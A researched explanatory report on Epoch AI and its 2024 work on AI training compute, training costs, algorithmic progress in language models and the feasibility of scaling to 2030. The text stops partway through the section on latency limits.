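# Epoch AI's 2024 research on AI scaling and the FrontierMath benchmark

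## Epoch AI and the rising cost of training

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and uses them to estimate how fast the field is changing. Its main product is a public database of AI models, which lists each model's size, training data, hardware and computation where Epoch AI can find or estimate them. In November 2026 the database held more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

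Jaime Sevilla, now chief executive, founded Epoch AI in 2022 with Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. At launch, the institute said its mission was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, was its fiscal sponsor, providing the new project's legal and financial structure.

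Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grants that Epoch AI lists from it total about $48 million between June 2022 and October 2026. The institute also takes paid work from companies and governments. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, supported the study of training costs, and OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI also holds some semiconductor and AI shares, which is relevant because it publishes forecasts of AI investment.

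Epoch AI spent about $3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 Impact Report*, and published most of the work for which people now cite it. In a March paper, it estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. It published a new estimate of how fast training runs were growing in May, and its study of what they cost on 3 June. In August it released a long report on whether the growth could last until 2030. In November it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI, followed by the Benchmarking Hub, a website where it posts test results for leading models.

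### Compute and scaling laws

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer predicts the next token over and over and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the error. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the extra letter, is a speed.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model, and for a language model a simple rule gives it:

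C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

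Developers keep raising this number because the return on it is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data. Researchers at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, and E is the part of it that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, each at its own slow rate, so a developer who enlarges only the model is soon limited by the data term. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute reduces the error most at about 20 tokens per parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it. Putting D = 20N into the first formula gives C ≈ 120N², so four times the compute can train a model twice as large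 on twice as much text. Because α and β are both well below one, each further cut in the error takes a multiple of the previous compute.

In May 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year, a range that summarizes several separate fits. Across all the notable models in its database, compute grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. For frontier models, meaning those among the ten with the most training compute when they came out, it grew 5.3 times a year, slowing to about 4.2 around 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3. Compute for language models grew 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, but they started small, and growth slowed to roughly fivefold a year once the largest had caught up with the rest of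 the field in about 2020.

As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at fourfold growth a year. This gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, the date of Google's Gemini Ultra. Its direct estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The test favors the extrapolation, since both models were also used to estimate the growth rate. Epoch AI acknowledged that a forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between growth rates of about three and seven times a year. Still, the trend has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, gives fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models since 2020.

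### Pricing a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs from the hardware. They began with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 41 counted as frontier models. The paper's first version, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) summarized in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, had up to 45, and the February 2025 revision hardly changed the results. The team also collected 142 historical purchase and rental prices for 24 types of chip.

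Their preferred method rests on depreciation. A developer that buys chips for a training run still has them afterwards, so charging the whole purchase price to the run would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charged only the value that the hardware lost during the run, which is the amortized cost. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come onto the market. An earlier Epoch AI study had found performance per dollar improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.4, and they let the value of a chip fall at the same rate. After one year it is worth 72% of its price, and after a little over two years half. The cost of the run is then approximately:

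value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they ran, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last two factors multiply to about 0.32, the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at the starting rate.

Nvidia's A100, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Adding the rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.66, and the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, so one chip in a working cluster costs roughly $30,000. If training starts when the chip is new, it costs 30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760, or about $1.10 an hour. A developer that starts training a year later pays about $0.80 an hour, because the chip has lost 28% of its value. The formula treats the decline as a straight line, which slightly overstates the loss over a full year (32% instead of 28%) but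 matters little for runs that last weeks or months.

They also added the cost of electricity, which they calculated from the servers' rated power, the share of that power the servers actually draw, the overhead for cooling and the industrial price of electricity.

The cost estimates are weakest for Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google does not sell them and so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues took an estimated manufacturing cost as the low end and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip as the high end, and used the geometric mean of the two. For the TPU v4, the range is about $2,200 to $12,100, which gives an estimate of about $5,200.

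The second method is much simpler and multiplies chip-hours by the hourly cloud rental price at the time. It gives costs about twice as high on average, since rental prices include the cloud company's margin and most frontier developers own their hardware or have private deals. The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay. It requires a list of contributors and much guesswork, and the team applied it to only four models.

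Costs grew at similar rates whichever way the team priced the hardware:

| How the cost is measured | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware plus energy | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without Google's TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 |

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate. For a model trained on Nvidia's chips, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate. GPT-4's cost, estimated at $40 million, the highest in the study, could therefore be anywhere from about $12 million to $160 million. Only two models allowed a comparison with reported costs, and the amortized estimate was low for both. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, suggests a cost of about $2 million, compared with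 an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, cost about $1.2 million, which fell between its amortized and rental estimates.

If every cost estimate is off by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, but errors that change over time distort it. This makes the second row of the table important, because excluding the models with guessed TPU prices raises growth from 2.4 to 3.0, a statistically significant difference. Changing the depreciation rate has little effect. Faster depreciation makes a run use up a larger share of the hardware's value, but it also makes the hardware worth less when the run begins, and the two effects partly cancel.

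Amortized cost also leaves out the largest obstacle for a newcomer, which is buying the cluster. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, twenty times the amortized cost of the run. The formula gives a similar ratio in an ordinary case, where three months of training on chips bought a year and a half earlier uses up about 5% of their original price. The chips can still be used for other work, but the buyer has to pay the full price up front.

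In the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in full (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total amortized development cost, including equity. Chips, servers and networking accounted for 47–64%, and energy for only 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain of these estimates. For most of the models, the team assumed that a typical listed contributor spent about a fifth of a full-time job on the project, at $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 names, has the highest staff share, which the team suspected was too high. Without equity, the range for staff falls to 19–33%.

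The team estimated that developing a model, including experiments, takes about 2.2 times the compute of its final training run, with a range of 1.2 to 4. GPT-4's amortized hardware cost over the whole project was $90 million.

### Cost growth against compute growth

Training compute equals spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. If spending grows 2.4 times a year and hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.4 times a year, compute should grow about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's own estimate is higher, at least four times a year.

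Part of the gap arises because the 1.4 is for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Developers have moved to shorter number formats, which chips process faster, and Cottier and colleagues noted that one-time gains from lower precision would raise the rate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold gain over ten years to this change, or about 1.23 times a year, and 3.3 × 1.23 is 4.1. The match is closer than the data justify, because the periods differ and a one-time gain is not spread evenly over the years.

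TPU prices could explain the gap just as well. Among the models without TPUs, costs grew 3.0 times a year, which implies that compute grew about 4.1 times a year without any correction for precision. The two explanations cannot both be fully right, because together they imply that compute grew about fivefold a year. Uncertainty in the cost trend could also account for nearly all of the difference, since its upper end of 2.9 implies compute growth of almost exactly four times a year.

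Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into three factors. Since 2018, the number of chips in a frontier training run has grown about 1.7 times a year, the length of the run 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Together, the first two increase chip-hours about 2.6 times a year, close to the growth in cost. Training costs have therefore risen mostly because developers use more chips for longer, while the cost of an hour on the newest chip has stayed roughly level.

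More recent figures suggest that costs are rising faster. The November 2026 dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates implies that compute grows about 5.2 times a year, in line with the dashboard's figure of fivefold growth.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4, starting at $40 million in March 2023. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the amortized cost of the final training run for the most expensive publicly announced model would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. They thought this might happen sooner because their estimates could be too low. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year.

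As far as outsiders can tell, Amodei's date was too early. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Multiplying the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster size, training duration and hourly price gives a cost of about $480 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost slightly below $500 million in a footnote but uses $200 million in the main text, so the figure is uncertain.

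The best-documented case is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2024, and cost $490 million. Calculating the cost from rental prices or from depreciation gives the same figure, but both methods use the same estimate of hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI, so they could both be wrong. On the 2024 trend line, a record run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million, so the estimate for Grok 4 is above the trend.

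Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts Grok 4's cost at roughly ten times GPT-4's. If costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4, they would have passed a billion dollars around May 2026.

There are two plausible reasons for the silence. Developers of closed models have disclosed much less since early 2025, so a run of that size could have happened without outsiders being able to estimate its cost. Companies also found cheaper ways to improve their models for a while. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the reinforcement learning that follows the main training on text and used a smaller model for it. Some good models also did not need record budgets. Claude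 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2025). With less than a month to go, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, but it looks more likely to be right than wrong, mainly because of how much the leading companies now spend in total.

The total cost of being a frontier developer passed a billion dollars long ago. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released took about 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found shares of 23% and 12% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These shares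 are far below the one Cottier and colleagues assumed, which was nearly half, although the two are not strictly comparable because Cottier and colleagues considered a single model and Denain and Wu considered whole companies. Even so, the cost of a final run understates the cost of being a frontier developer by a factor of roughly ten.

Compute spending has grown very quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute spending at $16 billion in 2025, with $50 billion planned for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on the final runs of one year's models.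 That would be enough to include a billion-dollar run, but the calculation shows only that OpenAI could afford one.

Cottier and colleagues concluded that if costs kept growing, only a few large companies and governments could train frontier models, shutting out academic researchers and leaving little public oversight. They granted that a small group of developers might find it easier to coordinate on safety. The prediction has mostly held, though a company without large profits could still compete if lenders were confident in its future revenue. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project.

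Staying somewhat behind the frontier is far cheaper. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Denain and Wu suggest that if leading companies spend most of their money finding out what works, followers can avoid much of that expense by learning from published papers or from the leaders' own models. Their data fit this explanation for MiniMax but do not clearly fit it for Z.ai.

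## How fast language-model algorithms improved

A developer can improve a language model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Better network designs, training methods and data all reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. A method that halves the required compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so forecasters often calculate a model's effective compute by multiplying its physical training compute by the efficiency gained since some base year.

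Epoch AI published its best-known estimate of the pace in March 2024. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 each year. A revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

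### Estimating progress from published results

Instead of training models, the team collected results that others had published. They gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, and 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, came with all the information they needed. Each had a score on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. These tests measure how well a model predicts text, and the error they yield is the L of the scaling law in the previous section. The team let that law improve with the calendar:

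L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

N is still the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. t is the number of years since a base year. a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods get more out of each parameter and each token. If a is 0.35, a model published two years after the base year performs as if it had twice as many parameters, so parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months. If b is 0.69, data efficiency doubles every 12 months.

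Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up, and the doubling times T combine like this:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, compute efficiency doubles every 8 months. Over two years, parameter efficiency doubles once and data efficiency doubles twice, so compute efficiency doubles three times, an eightfold gain.

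The central values of the fit in the NeurIPS version imply that data efficiency doubled about every six and a half months while parameter efficiency hardly changed. This split means little, because a higher rate for parameters and a lower one for data fit the results about equally well, but the combined rate is much steadier.

The team also had to choose the formula's details, such as whether each test should have its own constants. They considered 15 variants, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme values, for 90 specifications in total. To compare them, they removed one language model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, checked how well it predicted the missing model's results, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred variant gives each test its own A and B but assumes a single rate of progress. It also drops E, which the team could not estimate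 precisely from the data. Variants in which the exponents α and β changed over time did almost as well, so the team could not tell whether new methods help all models equally or help large ones more. This question later became the main dispute about the paper.

The estimated time for the required compute to halve depends on the choice of formula more than the headline figure shows. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which assumed that the preferred formula was correct. For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data, which moved that formula's median from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They also pooled the results of different formulas for the headline estimate, which gave a median of 7.5 months and a 90% interval of about 2 to 22. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one, so the uncertainty grew by more than the difference in width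 between the two intervals. The required compute falls by a factor of 1.5 a year if it halves every 22 months, and by a factor of 64 if it halves every 2 months.

The team doubted the fast end of this range, with good reason. As a rough check, they looked for later models that matched an earlier one and compared the training compute directly. Models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, implied a halving time of 11.7 months, and a second comparison implied 16.6 months. Both are longer than the headline estimate. They are based on a handful of models, but they do not depend on the formula.

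### Scale and algorithms

The paper puts algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 at a factor of about 22,000, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months, or 14.4 times in all. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally. It is an extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data. Such a gain would be hard to observe because early researchers did not train language models with huge amounts of compute. They also noted that some methods help only in large models, and that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one.

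The team used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit between scale and algorithms. The effect of each factor depends on the order in which they are added. For example, more data reduces the error by a different amount depending on whether it comes before or after a better algorithm. The Shapley method therefore averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Larger models and more data account for about 76% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and algorithms account for 24%. Algorithms account for only 5% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2, released a year later.

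Overall, the paper attributes 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. In one of its comparisons, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement between 2012 and 2016, which is above the overall range. The team called the individual percentages illustrative because they use only the central values of the preferred formula.

The team also estimated the value of the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 that underlies most current language models. It largely replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one token at a time. In the fitted formula, using a transformer lowers a model's error by 5.4%. Error falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to match it (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace. The calculation assumes that the transformer lowers error by the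 same percentage at every scale.

### Gains that depend on scale

Later experiments contradict that assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. One of them, Neil Thompson of MIT, had also worked on the 2024 paper. They ran ablation tests on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

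Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word order improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the schedule that controls the size of each training step improved it by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components gives a predicted factor of 3.4, but a model with the older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with the newer versions. At this small scale, the combined gain from everything the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, was less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for innovations the team had not tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

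The rest appeared when they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM, so its advantage widened. In an early version of the results, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. The second scale-dependent innovation was the Chinchilla rule, which replaced an earlier recipe that made models too large for their data.

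In a summary presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues reported that these trends, extended to the compute of 2023's models, account for a 6,930-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, close to 90% of that gain comes from innovations that help more at larger scale. A later revision lowers the total to about 3,360, although its abstract still gives the old figure. The new total is roughly 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else). In doublings, these factors are 8.5, 1.9 and 1.4, so the first two, which are the scale-dependent innovations, make up 88% of the gain.

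The remaining gap is wider than the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues describe between their total of 3,360 and the figure of 22,000, because their total covers eleven years and the 22,000 covers only nine. Comparing the yearly rates, 2.1 and 2.8, is fairer, and over eleven years that difference compounds to a factor of more than 25. Their total is also uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result extends a trend across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or about 36,000.

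The finding that gains depend on scale is more robust than the estimated total, and it changes what a rate of progress means. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, since the company has invented nothing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, therefore concludes that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of method. This is too harsh, because the savings are real for anyone who trains at the frontier and would otherwise be using an LSTM. But many readers have used the figure to judge how often researchers find better methods, and it is a poor guide to that.

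### Better data

Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, reassessed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and largely accepted this criticism, agreeing that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few innovations. Ho objected that the case rests mainly on one study with a very long extrapolation. Ho also objected that scale cannot explain why models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, while better data could.

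Beren Millidge had argued most fully for crediting data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which objects to calling all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic". Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic text written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons overstate the savings because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

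Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44, so these gains overlap too.

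The experiment supports Millidge's view that data is important, but it does not show that data explains the estimates of fast progress, since 1.57 is lower than almost all of them. It leaves out synthetic data, new sources of text and any gain that appears only in larger models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on low-quality text without much harm.

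Ho's own guess was a tenfold gain per year across all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho based it on conflicting evidence and said it could easily change.

### Why the estimates differ

Some later estimates are higher still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty to compare models with no benchmarks in common. Their main method gives a gain of about 6 times a year. Aaron Scher (2025) measured how quickly later models matched levels that earlier ones had reached, and found a median gain of 16 times a year.

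| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute for a fixed error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.5–64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Advantage over the LSTM as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Compute for a fixed level across many benchmarks | 6× (2–50×) |
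| Scher (2025) | Compute for later models to match earlier ones | 16× (overall guess 20×, range 2–200×) |
| Ho's guess (2026) | All training, including after pre-training | 10× (2–50×) |

Much of the disagreement comes from how performance is measured. The 2024 paper measures how well models predict Wikipedia and similar text, while most later work uses benchmarks of questions and tasks. Developers choose training data with these tasks in mind, so efficiency on benchmarks can rise much faster than efficiency at predicting text. Some of that gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

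Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can learn from the leaders' papers and models. Distillation lowers the cost of reaching a known level, but it does not help the company with the most compute go beyond it. Scher's figure of 16 is therefore a better measure of how soon followers can match a leader than of how fast the leader improves. Another figure, about 3 times a year, is for the cost of running models. That has little to do with the cost of training them, so the figure does not confirm the 2024 estimate, although the two look similar.

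Every estimate drawn from published models is also subject to selection bias, a problem Whitfill (2025) raised against the 2024 paper in particular in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 paper's formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. In reality, some have better methods than others, and a laboratory's methods influence how much data and compute it uses. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the formula attributes some of the improvement to the data and understates progress. If they use less data because they can succeed with less, the formula overstates progress.

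The estimate may overstate the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while the fit to published models gave about 0.04. A low exponent inflates the estimate because the less extra data seems to help, the more of it a laboratory would need to match one year's better methods. Taken at face value, the difference means that the true rate is nine times slower, so the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill called this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the limited range of model sizes in its data. Ho nevertheless described the objection as potentially devastating.

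Training compute has grown four to five times a year, and better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year, so effective compute has grown 12 to 15 times a year. This calculation works as a description of the past, but it can mislead as a forecast if the gains from algorithms depend on the growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute then stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stall, however good the algorithms became.

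## Whether training runs could keep growing until 2030

If the gains from better algorithms depend partly on growing compute, it matters how long compute can keep growing. In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. They examined whether fourfold yearly growth in training compute was technically feasible until the end of the decade, and only briefly discussed whether companies would choose to pay for it.

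Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, which could produce only rudimentary text in 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The 2030 run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI thought a similar advance in ability was possible, though equal ratios of compute need not bring equal gains.

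The team examined four limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency, meaning unavoidable delays in the computation. For each, they modeled the supply in 2030 and calculated the largest training run it would allow. They gave every uncertain input a low, middle and high value, fitted a probability distribution to the three, and drew many random combinations. Some inputs are correlated. For example, slow chip progress tends to come with long runs, because developers then lose less by training for longer.

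The ranges below are 80% intervals. An H100-equivalent is an amount of chip capacity equal to one Nvidia H100.

| Limit | Main quantity in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

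A training run has to stay within all four limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size. The team expected power to be the lowest, followed by chips. Many of the inputs are informed guesses, and the reliability of the intervals depends on how accurate those guesses are.

### Power

The estimate of power demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it on 16,000 H100 chips. One H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and other overhead add a fifth to the total, for about 1,700 watts per chip and 27 megawatts (MW) for all 16,000.

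Six years of growth at 4.1 times a year makes a training run about 5,000 times larger. Power grows much less. The team expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that. They also expected runs to last three times as long, which cuts the power needed at any moment to a third. Together these factors make 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

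All US data centers together used an average of a little over 20 gigawatts (GW) at the time, mostly for work unrelated to AI.

To estimate the power supply, the team began with the roughly 40 GW that US data centers could draw at their peak. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, such as websites and ordinary cloud computing, would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The team guessed that the company with the most power would hold a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one training run. They got the 80% by assuming that running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, while training this year's models takes four times as much. A single training run could then use about 26% of the 30 GW, or 8 GW, spread over several sites.

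So the trend fits, but not by much. The 30 GW is sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If capacity grew 10% a year, only about 12 GW would remain for AI and 3 GW for a single run. At 30% a year, which the team also considered achievable, a single run could have about 35 GW.

Distance is a fairly small obstacle to splitting a run between sites, because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of data, and a signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop linking the main US data center regions. The amount of data they must exchange is a bigger problem. With one 2024 switch per site, the limit would be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI expected the links of 2030 to allow at least ten times that. A single campus might even be enough, since running at 5 GW for a little over 300 days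 would also give 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Developers could also pay for new power plants. The team estimated that building and running gas plants would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, which a company able to afford the chips could probably also afford. Delays would be harder to overcome than the cost. New transmission lines take about ten years in the United States, and new plants had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. The team therefore assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

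### Chips

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents working for six months at 40% of their peak speed. Nvidia expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had enough capacity to make the processors themselves, since two million H100s would take only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and memory makers expected roughly similar growth. From these plans the team projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30–100% a year, while new chips would get about 44% faster each year.

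The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This excludes chips that would go to competing buyers and chips that companies need to run their models.

### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of the 2030 target, so text alone would run out about a year before then.

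Images and video could fill the gap. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and the team counted each image or second as about 22 tokens. That adds some 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the data. Compute rises with the square of the data, so this allows almost four times the compute. The team gave a factor of ten, which would require about three times the data. But an image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knew how much pictures help a model to reason. This is why the range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude.

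Epoch left synthetic data out of the calculation. Models can generate useful training text where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and the team estimated that generating all of a model's data this way would roughly double the compute needed. But there was little evidence that it would work at full scale, and some researchers feared that models trained mostly on other models' output would degrade.

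### The latency wall

Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. Each training step processes one batch of tokens and then updates the model's parameters, and the next step can't start until that update is finished. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then back. The team estimated that this takes at least about 120 microseconds per layer for chips within one server.

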